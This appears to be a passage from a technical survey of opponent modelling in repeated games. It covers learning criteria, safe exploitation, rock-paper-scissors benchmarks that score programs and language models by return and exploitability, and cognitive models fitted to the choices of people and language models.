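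Two players with low RP-Regret can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two players with low external regret end up defecting. But low RP-Regret doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two players that always defect also have zero RP-Regret, because defection is the best response to an opponent that defects whatever happens.

### Three criteria and a target class

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, take a different approach and state how much an agent should earn against different kinds of opponent. Its average payoff must come within a small margin ε of the following amounts:

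| Criterion | Opponent | Required average payoff, to within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of a stated target class | What the best response to that opponent earns |
| Safety | Anyone | The maximin payoff |
| Compatibility | A copy of the agent | The agent's lowest payoff in any undominated Nash equilibrium |

An equilibrium is undominated if no other equilibrium gives one player more without giving the other less. The agent must meet these requirements with high probability and within a reasonable number of rounds, whereas many earlier criteria applied only in the limit of an infinitely long game.

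The criteria are of little use until the target class is specified. Powers and Shoham designed their algorithm for stationary opponents, which choose with the same probabilities in every round regardless of earlier play. Tit-for-tat is not in this class, so an agent facing it needs to earn only the maximin payoff of 1 per round. Constant defection then meets all three criteria in the prisoner's dilemma. If the class also includes opponents that react to the previous round, the agent must earn about 3 per round against tit-for-tat, and constant defection fails.

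Researchers have to restrict the class of opponents. A class containing every possible opponent would include some that behave differently after every history, so their past moves provide no information about their future ones. Shoham and colleagues add that researchers should justify the class as a reasonable set of opponents that are worth playing well against. Otherwise, they could choose the opponents that their algorithm happens to beat.

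The algorithm for stationary opponents shows how an agent can combine the criteria. It begins with the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent learned to respond to it, and records what the opponent does. If the opponent's action frequencies stay steady, the algorithm switches to the best response. If they don't, it keeps its opening strategy if that has produced high payoffs, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff falls below the maximin payoff, it plays the maximin strategy for a while. A tournament compared it with other algorithms in matches of 200,000 rounds. It got the highest payoff against every opponent except itself.

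*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) later added algorithms for opponents with limited memory. It also made the self-play requirement stricter. Two copies of an agent must now reach an outcome where neither could do better without making the other worse off, so an agent fails if it and its copy always defect.

### Two opponents that look the same

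A target class can be too large even if it contains only two opponents. Suppose the focal agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against either an unconditional cooperator or grim trigger, and doesn't know which. As long as the agent cooperates, both opponents do too, so it can't learn which one it faces without defecting.

Let k be the round in which the agent first defects. From then on, its best action against either opponent is to keep defecting. Its total payoff is then

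3(k − 1) + 5(101 − k) = 502 − 2k against the cooperator,

3(k − 1) + 5 + (100 − k) = 102 + 2k against grim trigger.

The best possible total against the cooperator is 500, which requires k = 1. The best total against grim trigger is 302, which requires k = 100. An agent that first defects in round k therefore falls short by 2k − 2 points against the cooperator and by 200 − 2k against grim trigger. The two shortfalls add up to 198 for every k, and to 202 for an agent that never defects. Every agent therefore falls short by at least 99 points on average against one of the two opponents, even if it chooses k at random. Playing more rounds does not help, because each extra round adds 2 points to the combined shortfall.

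Powers and colleagues deal with a similar pair of opponents by relaxing their criterion. The agent only has to earn as much as is still possible after an initial period of exploration. This makes the criterion achievable, but it also allows a serious mistake during exploration. An agent that provokes grim trigger in that period and earns 1 per round from then on still meets the criterion.

A learner's early actions can lower its payoff for a long time even if its partner, unlike grim trigger, doesn't punish them forever. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider partners with whom repeating any given action eventually earns the same average payoff regardless of earlier play. Fictitious play is one example in games where both players receive the same payoffs. If the learner has repeated one action for 1,000 rounds,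 a partner using fictitious play may need to see about 1,000 rounds of another action before it changes its own.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that every learner does badly against some partner, even when partners are forgiving, because a partner can keep taking longer to respond. The learner then never finds out what a lasting commitment would earn. Their proof uses a game in which the players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With ten actions, every learner has some partner against which it earns about 0.32 points less per round than the best fixed action would.

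In an evaluation, an agent therefore cannot identify some opponents without a probe that loses points. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 earns 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it loses one point. Against grim trigger, an agent that defects in round 1 loses 198 points.

A fair standard is the highest average score that any single strategy could earn against the whole pool of opponents. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of unconditional cooperators and grim triggers. Playing the best response to each opponent would earn an average of (500 + 302)/2 = 401 points, but an agent that doesn't know in advance which opponent it faces can average at most 302. If an experimenter used 401 as the standard, every such agent would fall at least 99 points short, and the experimenter might wrongly blame poor opponent modelling.

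The agent's choice of whether to probe is also ambiguous. If the agent believes its opponent is more likely to be grim trigger than the cooperator, it should wait until the last round to defect. An agent that has never thought of probing would produce almost the same record.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

In a zero-sum game, an agent that exploits its opponent risks being exploited in return. An agent that settles on rock, as it should against R226BOT, would lose every round to an opponent that detected the pattern and switched to paper.

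*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off between exploitation and safety in symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and prospects. Equilibrium play never loses on average, but may win nothing from a weak opponent. Over T rounds, a no-regret algorithm can win an amount proportional to T from an opponent with a steady weakness, but may lose an amount proportional to √T against a strong one. Müller and colleagues prove that an agent can win in proportion to T while keeping its expected loss below a constant that does not depend on T.

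Their algorithm plays a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and a no-regret learner, starting with very little weight on the learner. When the payoffs indicate that some other fixed strategy would have beaten the equilibrium strategy by a set margin, it doubles the learner's weight and starts a new phase. Compared with equilibrium play, it can lose at most 1 unit in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. It leaves a phase only after gaining at least as much as it risked in that phase. An agent that enters the fourth phase is therefore ahead by at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units and can then lose at most 8, for a net loss of at most 1.

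This works only if the equilibrium strategy uses every action with some minimum probability δ, because the agent sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes. In rock-paper-scissors, δ is one third. If the equilibrium never uses some actions, the algorithm can ignore them too, but it then misses any gains that depend on them. Any agent that keeps its loss constant must, in the worst case, give up winnings that grow at least as fast as √(T/δ).

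In a short match, the agent can forgo almost the whole gain this way. With the settings from Müller and colleagues' proof, a 1,000-round match against R226BOT would almost always end during the first phase. The learner would have a weight of about 0.7%, so the agent would win at most about 3 of the available 400 points.

The algorithm worked faster in the experiments, which used 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker. One opponent played the equilibrium strategy except that it always bet when it held a jack, the lowest card. Equilibrium play won nothing from this opponent. The new algorithm also started cautiously and avoided the early losses of an ordinary no-regret learner, but it later won at nearly the highest possible rate.

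The guarantee against large losses holds for any opponent, but the guarantee of large gains relies on external regret and so assumes that the opponent's play doesn't depend on the agent's moves. An opponent that reacts could switch to its equilibrium strategy as soon as the agent began to exploit it, and the agent would then win nothing more. Müller and colleagues leave open how far an agent can safely exploit such opponents in zero-sum games.

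## Scoring an agent against a pool of opponents

An experimenter can measure the gains and risks of exploitation by playing an agent against a fixed pool of programs and recording its average winnings and worst result. The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark by Lanctot and colleagues does this with 1,000-round matches against 43 programs, including R226BOT. Most of the programs come from a competition that the computer scientist Darse Billings ran in 1999.

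### Billings's competitions

*RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) is an online discussion in which the organiser set out the rules for an upcoming rock-paper-scissors contest ("RoShamBo" is another name for the game). Billings announced that the field would contain weak programs. He refused entries that played uniformly at random and said entrants shouldn't want to submit one, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He called random play "optimal" but asked for "maximal" play, which risks losing in order to exploit weak opponents.

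Several of the weak programs ignore their opponent. RockBot always plays rock, RotateBot cycles through the three moves, and PiBot takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others react in simple ways. CopyBot plays whatever beats the opponent's last move, and FreqBot2 plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move.

The competition had two rankings. One added up the points from all matches, which rewarded programs for beating weak opponents by large margins. According to *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma), the other counted only matches won and treated any margin of up to 50 points as a draw. Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder came first in both. Boing Boing (2002) quotes a report that it won all 25 runs of the open tournament and all six sets of "Best of the Best" tournaments.

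### How Iocaine Powder and Greenberg play

Iocaine Powder starts with several simple predictors. One counts the opponent's past moves. Others find the previous time the latest sequence of moves occurred and predict that the opponent will repeat the move it made next. For example, if the last three moves were rock, paper, paper, and the opponent played scissors after that sequence last time, the prediction is scissors. The program runs this search with six lengths of history, so it doesn't rely on a single length chosen in advance.

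Iocaine Powder also allows for opponents at different levels of reasoning. Lu (2011), in *Rock paper scissors algorithms*, explains how it gets several strategies from a single prediction, here that the opponent will play rock:

| What the opponent expects Iocaine Powder to play | Opponent's move | Iocaine Powder's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Rock | Paper |
| Paper | Scissors | Rock |
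| Rock | Paper | Scissors |

One more step of reasoning leads back to paper, so three replies cover every level. Iocaine Powder gets three more by running the same predictor on its own past moves. If the predictor forecasts rock, an opponent with a similar predictor would play paper, so Iocaine Powder would play scissors. Two further levels of reasoning give the other two replies, for a total of six strategies per predictor.

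After every round, Iocaine Powder works out how each of its strategies would have done against the opponent's actual move, including those it didn't use, and then plays the one with the best record. This protects it against an opponent that learns to counter its current strategy, because that strategy starts to lose and one designed for such an opponent starts to win. One of the options is a random guess, whose score stays close to zero. When all the others have negative scores, the program switches to random play and stops losing on average.

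Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, won the second competition in 2000. It extends Iocaine Powder with more predictors and better methods of matching histories. Bédard-Couture and Kharma note that its code is public but undocumented, so it is hard to tell exactly what was improved. Iocaine Powder still finished third, even though entrants could read its code by then.

### Return and exploitability

Lanctot and colleagues define three scores. Let u(π, b) be the average number of points that agent π wins from program b over a match, and let P be the pool. Then

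population return = average over b in P of u(π, b),

within-population exploitability = maximum over b in P of −u(π, b),

aggregate score = population return − within-population exploitability.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
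| RussRocker4 | 172.33 | 529.75 | −357.42 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

Greenberg beats opponents in the pool by 288 points on average, and none of them beats it by more than 4. The random player is about as hard to exploit but wins nothing on average, so exploitability alone would rate the two almost equally. Population return alone would hide the weakness of RussRocker4, which wins a respectable 172 points on average but loses to one program in the pool by 530. RussRocker4 came fourth in the first competition, according to the International Computer Games Association's history, *Roshambo*. The rock-only player scores badly on both measures because most of the pool soon learns to play paper against it.

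The random player's 9.31 is mostly noise, which shrinks as the number of matches grows. With ten matches per opponent, the luckiest of 43 opponents would seem to win about 18 points per match from a random player. With 50 matches, the figure would be about 8. With 1,000, it should be below 2, and Lanctot and colleagues measured 1.20 for the pool's own random player over that many matches. This noise matters for language models, which tend to play few matches because they are expensive to run.

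Within-population exploitability can also underestimate true exploitability, because the most damaging possible opponent may not be in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues checked this by training eight reinforcement learners against each program separately. The best learner won 420 points on average, while the best opponent from the pool won 316.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures exploitability without a pool, in a game where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. For each prompt, it uses half of a model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earns, which prevents lucky estimates from inflating the result. Without a randomiser, the opponent's gain ranged from 15.9% of its equilibrium payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56.2% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models could use a randomiser,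 the gain fell below 14% for all six. This method measures how predictable a model is at a given prompt, whereas an opponent in the rock-paper-scissors pool has to discover the pattern during the match.

### Learning agents in 2023

Lanctot and colleagues then scored several kinds of learning agent. The table gives the best result for each:

| Agent | Trained against the pool | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
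|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL | Yes | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | No | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser with history experts | No | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| IMPALA, a reinforcement learner | No | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Q-learning with a ten-round memory | No | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |

(Lanctot and colleagues print 8.10 as the last score, apparently because they added the exploitability instead of subtracting it.)

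IMPALA and Q-learning trained independently, each against another learner of the same type, and scored close to random play. Neither had trained against a RockBot or a CopyBot, so their training gave them little incentive to learn how to exploit one. Q-learning was also limited by its table, which needs a separate entry for every possible recent history. Ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories, and training lasted at most a billion rounds, so most of them can't have come up even once. With a one-round memory, the table was small enough to fill easily, but Q-learning became so predictable that its aggregate score was −1,526.

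The regret minimisers adjust their play during the match to do nearly as well as the best of a set of alternatives. When the alternatives were only the three moves, the best aggregate score was 41. Lanctot and colleagues then ran a separate learner for each possible outcome of the previous round, which raised the best score to 120. Using a separate learner for each possible outcome of the last two rounds lowered it to 74, because 1,000 rounds spread over 81 cases leave only about 12 per case.

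*History experts* use the past more efficiently. Each of six experts recommends a move based on the previous round: the opponent's last move, the agent's own last move, or a move that beats or loses to one of these. Against CopyBot, for example, the expert that recommends whatever loses to the agent's last move is always right. If the agent has just played rock, CopyBot plays paper and the expert recommends scissors. Every round gives evidence about all six experts, so the agent can quickly learn which to follow. The best version, with an aggregate score of 148.5, uses an algorithm with guarantees for any stretch of the match, which suits opponents that change their play.

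The language model agent had no training in the game. The experimenters give it a prompt with a description of repeated rock-paper-scissors between two players, the moves so far as pairs of letters, and a request for the next move. They take whichever of R, P and S the model rates most likely as its forecast of the opponent's move, and always play the move that beats it.

| Chinchilla model | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
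|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| 1 billion | 177.2 | 174.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
| 70 billion | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

The largest model would have come fourth among the 43 programs, behind Greenberg, Iocaine Powder and Biopic. Population return hardly changes between the two largest models, and almost all of the improvement comes from smaller losses to the strongest programs. Iocaine Powder beat the 7-billion-parameter model by 149 points per match and the 70-billion-parameter model by 29.

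The largest model earned two thirds of its population return from six very predictable programs, including RockBot, RotateBot and CopyBot, winning between 846 and 1,000 points from each. The smallest model did nearly as well against these six, but it lost about 13 points per match on average against the other 37 programs, while the largest won about 79.

The agent is also far more exploitable than one would infer from 45.8. It always plays the counter to the model's top forecast, with no randomness. No program from 1999 or 2000 could run that model, but an opponent that ran it on the same record could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds.

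### PopRL and unfamiliar opponents

IMPALA did much better when Lanctot and colleagues trained it against a randomly chosen program from the pool in each match. Its population return rose to about 220. To test how much of this skill carried over to new opponents, they trained the agent against 33 of the programs and scored it against the other ten, repeating this with 50 different choices of the ten. The agent won only 120 to 130 points per match against the unfamiliar programs. This is still substantial, and the agent could not have achieved it by recalling a counter-strategy for each program.

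To improve on this, they gave the network a second task during training, which was to identify its opponent. An extra output assigns a probability to each program in the training pool, and a wrong answer adds to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − ρ) × reinforcement-learning loss + ρ × identification loss.

The network never receives the opponent's identity as an input and must infer this from the moves. The task trains it to retain whatever distinguishes one program from another. With ρ set to 0.5, the return against unfamiliar programs increased by 11 to 16 points per match, depending on how long training had lasted. These programs are not on the network's list of candidates, so the gain must come from similarities between programs, many of which share methods such as counting moves or matching histories.

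*PopRL*, short for population reinforcement learning, adds a defence. Two copies of the agent learn at the same time. The training of each copy works as follows:

1. At the start of a match, the opponent is the other copy with probability p, and otherwise one of the 43 programs at random.
2. The agent plays the match while also trying to identify its opponent. There are now 44 possible answers, because the other copy is one of them.
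3. After a batch of matches, the algorithm updates the agent's weights using the combined loss.

Playing against the programs trains the agent to exploit weaknesses, and playing against the other copy penalises it for becoming predictable. PopRL's aggregate score of 247.0 is just short of Iocaine Powder's 250.0, but PopRL had trained against the same 43 programs used to score it, while the language model and the regret minimisers had not. The drop from 220 to about 125 for plain IMPALA suggests how large this advantage could be. Even with it, PopRL scored below the two best programs, which were over 20 years old.

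Lanctot and colleagues also tested prediction separately from play. They trained a network on recorded matches among 30 of the programs to predict each program's next move. It was right 69.1% of the time for matches among those 30 and 55.7% for matches among the 13 programs it had not seen. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Accuracy depended more on whether the network had seen the program it was predicting than on whether it had seen the opponent. When a familiar program played an unfamiliar one, the network was right 67.4% of the time for the familiar program and 57.8% for the unfamiliar one.

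A player that used predictions this accurate would score many points if its opponent didn't react. Suppose the player counters each predicted move, and wrong predictions lead equally often to a draw and a loss. An accuracy of 55.7% would then earn 0.557 − 0.443/2 ≈ 0.34 points per round, or about 335 per match. IMPALA won less than half of that against unfamiliar programs. The two networks learned different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But nobody acted on the predictions in the recorded matches, and a player that does act on them gives its opponent a pattern to detect.

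### Newer language models

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the language model test with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They used the same method of forecasting and countering, with 16 matches against each program.

| Gemma 3 model | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 167.0 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
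| 1 billion | 162.7 | 141.3 | 21.4 |
| 4 billion | 187.2 | 87.8 | 99.4 |
| 27 billion | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The smallest Gemma model scored almost 300 points more than the smallest Chinchilla model, even though the Chinchilla model is larger. But the best Gemma model scored lower than the best Chinchilla model, and scores within the Gemma family do not rise steadily with size. Both experiments tested pretrained models that only supplied the most likely next letter, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which can reason at length before they move.

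Hennes and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write complete rock-paper-scissors programs. The method starts with one program. Each repetition finds the equilibrium among the programs collected so far, which is a mixture that none of them can beat. It then prompts the model for a new program that beats this mixture and adds it to the collection. After 20 repetitions, the researchers scored the final mixture against the 43 competition programs, which the method had not used.

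The best version showed the model the code of up to five current opponents and let it revise programs that lost. It reached an aggregate score of 122.1, close to that of the largest Gemma model. A version that gave the model no information about its opponents had a decent population return of 135, but lost 614 points to the program that did best against it. Another version used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated mutation and selection. It had the lowest exploitability of all, 25.2, but a population return of only 50.5. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so the search concentrates on avoiding losses to strong ones.

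The most successful single program had a population return of 238.3, between those of Iocaine Powder and the third-place program. It combines 32 predictors and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score, so a few successful predictors soon dominate. One predictor finds the method that currently predicts the opponent best, assumes the opponent is using the same method on it, and counters the move the opponent would then choose.

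This is close to the design of Iocaine Powder, whose code has been public for over 20 years. Hennes and colleagues accept that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for the game, but argue that the model did more than retrieve a known pattern because it still had to respond to a specific mixture of new programs. That is reasonable, but knowing a strong general design would help against almost any mixture. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Gemini can write a program that models opponents than that it devised the method.

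### How far the score depends on the pool

In the discussion that Billings started before the first contest, Randolph Jones raised the main objection to such events. He argued that every non-random program has some opponent that beats it, so the winner would be whichever program was lucky in the choice of rivals. Billings replied that a strong program would defeat a large field of weaker ones and that the exact field would have "little bearing on the outcome". David desJardins asked why, in that case, Billings was adding weak programs.

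The results support Billings about the winner, Iocaine Powder. Its 25 victories in the open tournament rule out only luck in the random numbers, because it faced the same opponents each time. But it also won the "Best of the Best" tournaments and came third the next year against programs whose authors could study its code.

The ranking of agents with similar scores does depend on which opponents are in the pool. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has a slightly higher population return than the 7-billion-parameter one, 201.0 against 198.6. However, the smaller model scores 793 points against the program Inocencio, while the larger one scores only 382. If the pool contained a second copy of Inocencio, the smaller model would lead by 212.1 to 205.1.

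A larger pool would not necessarily solve this. Lanctot and colleagues suggest the online competition RPSContest as a source of more programs, but Bédard-Couture and Kharma point out that it does not limit submissions, that entrants often submit more than ten versions of the same program, and that many copies of one good program would lower everyone else's rank. RPSContest also measures success differently. It ranks programs by the share of matches they win, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so winning by 900 points counts no more than winning narrowly.

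Exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against the agent, so adding copies of an opponent already in the pool doesn't affect it, but adding or removing a single opponent can change it a great deal. PredBot did best against the largest Gemma model, winning 67.2 points per match, while the largest Chinchilla model beat PredBot by 67.6. Without PredBot in the pool, the Gemma model's aggregate score would be about 143 instead of 126.

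Such reversals are common in a game where no strategy is best against everyone. Greenberg does better than Iocaine Powder on all three scores, but only five programs in the pool do worse than Greenberg against every opponent, and only one does worse than Iocaine Powder against every opponent. An average cannot show which opponents an agent handles badly, so Lanctot and colleagues also publish the results for every pair of programs. In their comparison, PopRL and Greenberg get similar returns against many opponents but very different returns against several.

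According to the paper, the accuracy of the exploitability score is limited by how well the opponents in the pool can punish mistakes, and other games would need their own pools and perhaps their own scores. The results are meant for comparing agents on this one problem, not for ranking learning algorithms in general.

The aggregate score also gives equal weight to return and exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues justify this on the grounds that both are in points per match, and add that other purposes may call for other weights. Equal weighting in effect assumes that the agent meets a random member of the pool half the time and its worst opponent the other half. If an agent met its worst opponent more than about 55% of the time, the regret minimiser with history experts would rank above the Chinchilla model. If it always met a random member of the pool, Chinchilla would lead by 36 points.

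## Inferring the opponent model from a player's choices

An agent's average winnings do not show whether it predicted its opponent's moves or only repeated moves that had worked before. Psychologists and economists face the same problem with people, whose reasoning they cannot observe. They often write several theories of learning as formulas and check which one best predicts a player's choices from round to round. Researchers have begun to do the same with language models.

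### Fitting and checking a model

A candidate model takes the history and returns a probability for each of the player's possible next actions. It usually has a few adjustable parameters, such as how fast the influence of old rounds fades. For each candidate, the researcher finds the parameter values that make the player's actual choices most probable, then compares the results across candidates.

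One measure for this comparison is the *normalised likelihood*, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the player's choices. If the model assigned 0.8 to one choice and 0.2 to the next, the normalised likelihood is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that predicts uniform random play always scores one third. Models with many parameters can fit noise in the data, so researchers penalise each extra parameter or test the models on games they left out of the fitting.

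The top-ranked model may still be a bad model of the player, because it was only compared with the other candidates. Researchers therefore simulate the game with this model making the choices and check whether it behaves like the player. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because the model's history now contains its own choices instead of the player's, so an early error can affect later choices.

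It is also worth checking that the comparison can tell the candidates apart. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, simulated games with each of their candidate models and ran the comparison on them. The only notable confusion was between reward learning and variants of experience-weighted attraction, two of the candidates below.

### The candidate models

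Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, use a game that separates several of these candidates well. ("Mentalization" is psychologists' word for working out what others believe and intend.) In the *inspection game*, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The focal agent is always the employee, with these payoffs:

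| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent works** | 50 | 0 |
| **Focal agent shirks** | 0 | 50 |

*Reward learning* has no opponent model. The player keeps a value V for each action and, after each round, moves the value of the action it took towards the payoff r:

V ← V + η(r − V).

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single round counts. The player usually takes the action with the higher value, with some randomness.

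*Fictitious play* updates a forecast of the opponent's move instead. If q is the forecast probability that the employer will not inspect, then

q ← q + η(n − q),

where n is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. Unlike Brown's original version, this one gives recent rounds more weight. Shirking has the higher expected payoff when q is above one half.

*Influence play* also allows for the effect of the agent's own moves on the employer:

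q ← q + η(n − q) + κ(w − ŵ).

Here w is 1 if the agent worked and 0 if it shirked, ŵ is the agent's estimate of how likely the employer thought the agent was to work, and κ sets the weight of this second correction. An employer that sees more work than it expected has less reason to inspect, so q rises. Hampton and colleagues developed the model. *The social brain*, a review of research on social cognition, describes it as tracking how one's own actions influence the opponent.

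Suppose q and ŵ are both 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.4, and the agent has just shirked without being inspected. Under fictitious play, q rises to 0.65 and the agent should shirk again. Under influence play, q becomes 0.65 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the agent should work, because the employer has just seen it shirk. Influence players therefore tend to alternate. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, a study of people with brain injuries, treats alternation in this game as a marker of reasoning about the other player's mind.

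Rock-paper-scissors makes it easier to distinguish reward learning from fictitious play. Suppose a player plays rock and loses to paper. A reward learner lowers the value of rock but learns nothing about whether scissors is better than paper. A fictitious player expects more paper and leans towards scissors. *Experience-weighted attraction* combines the two approaches. It updates the value of the chosen action using its payoff, and the value of each other action using a fraction δ of the payoff it would have earned. Scissors would have earned 1, so its value rises if δ is above zero.

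Finally, *adaptive level-k models* estimate how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. In CHASE, the version by Buergi and colleagues, a level-0 player tends to repeat its own recent moves. If both players have mostly played rock, a level-0 opponent would play rock again, a level-1 opponent would counter the agent's rock with paper, and a level-2 opponent would expect the agent to play paper and choose scissors. If each type makes its predicted move 80% of the time and each other move 10% of the time, and all three types seem equally likely at first, seeing the opponent play scissors once raises the probability of level 2 to 80%. A second round with equally clear evidence raises it to 97%. The agent then responds to the opponent's most likely next move.

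### People and language models against 15 programs

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) fitted models to long games of rock-paper-scissors. They took their human data and opponents from an earlier study by the psychologists Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. A win scored 3 points, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each of the same programs.

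Seven of the programs follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. The other eight count the focal agent's past moves in various circumstances, such as after a win, then always counter the move they predict.

| Programs | Rule | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple ones | Shift from their own last move, or copy or beat the focal agent's | All players well above chance |
| Two based on outcomes | Stay or shift depending on whether they won, lost or drew | People and GPT OSS 120B near chance; the others better |
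| One complex one | As above, but also depends on their previous shift | All players near chance |
| Eight adaptive ones | Predict and counter the focal agent | Mostly lower win rates; the two hardest exploit people and GPT OSS 120B |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall, mainly because they detected patterns sooner. By the end of the games, people won about as often as these models did. GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, won less often as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not use a long history effectively.

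The language models' faster detection may be partly because their prompts contained every earlier round, whereas people saw the moves and result of each round as it ended and had to remember earlier ones. The prompt also told the models to consider the opponent's strategy. Even so, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better against the two hardest adaptive programs than the one-third win rate of random play.

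Language models' advantage over people is recent. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), people and six older language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, played 50-round games against two programs that chose moves based on the previous round's outcome. After winning, the first program usually repeated its move, and the second usually switched to the move that its last one beats. People did better than both programs. The language models averaged 4.5 more wins than the first program but 6.4 fewer than the second. Models trained to reason at length had no clear advantage, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst against the second program, with 20 fewer wins than the program.

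One habit can explain both results. After a loss, the language models mostly switched to the move their last one would have beaten, whichever program they faced. For example, if the agent lost with rock against paper, it next played scissors. This beats the first program, which usually plays paper again, and loses to the second, which usually switches to rock. An agent with this habit wins against the first program without learning anything about it. People changed their play more between programs, and repeated winning moves much more often against the second.

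### What the evolved programs contain

To find out how people and language models chose their moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes to a short Python program with up to ten parameters, and the system favoured simple programs that predicted well. The search used half of the games, and the researchers scored the resulting programs on the other half. For each player, they then selected the simplest program whose normalised likelihood was within 0.005 of the best.

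The best evolved programs predicted choices better than a version of experience-weighted attraction that allowed for opponents who reason about the player. They did at least as well as a neural network. Every selected program combines learned action values with some record of the opponent's moves, but these records differ in size:

| Player | What the opponent model tracks | Entries |
|---|---|---|
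| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often it plays each move after each of its own last moves | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | The same, after each pair of its own last two moves | 27 |

Wang and colleagues classify all the players as level 1, because none of these records allows for an opponent that is modelling the player. They attribute the higher win rates of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 to their larger opponent models.

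This explanation is plausible for a program that cycles through the three moves, since a player can learn the cycle from nine counts but not from three. It works less well for the two outcome-based programs, against which people did badly but the stronger models did not. Each of these programs' next move depends on both players' last moves, but the fitted opponent models record only the opponent's. Except in GPT OSS 120B's program, the tables of action values can capture the rule because they have separate entries for each combination of both players' last moves. The human program has such a table too, but the language models' programs also learn from the payoffs of actions they did not take, which could help them learn faster.

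The human program also models the opponent less fully than the table suggests. Its published code has no payoff table for working out a best response, although Wang and colleagues describe every program as forecasting the opponent's next move and playing the best response. The code uses the opponent's recent frequencies to decide which learned action values apply, which is closer to reward learning with some added context. The Gemini and GPT-5.1 programs do compute a forecast and the expected payoff of each move against it.

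The difference between 9 and 27 entries is even less certain. Programs evolved for one of the three stronger language models predicted the other two almost as well, losing at most 0.017 in normalised likelihood. The gap between people and language models was larger and statistically clear.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the programs reproduced the players' win rates. They gave the program the real history before each round of the recorded games and sampled its next choice. The win rates matched closely, especially against the non-adaptive opponents. This is weaker evidence than a simulation in which the program plays whole games, because the history was fixed.

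### Social chain-of-thought in the inspection game

Sohail and colleagues ran that harder simulation for the inspection game. Their players were 67 people and four language models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each game lasted 150 rounds, with a program that used influence play in the role of employer. The language models saw the last ten rounds in their prompt, while people had no written record.

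The researchers also tested *social chain-of-thought*, which means prompting the model to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues had earlier found that this helped in other repeated games. Sohail and colleagues did not use it with GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway.

| Player | Average payoff per round, standard prompt | With social chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
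| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| People | 27.3 | – |

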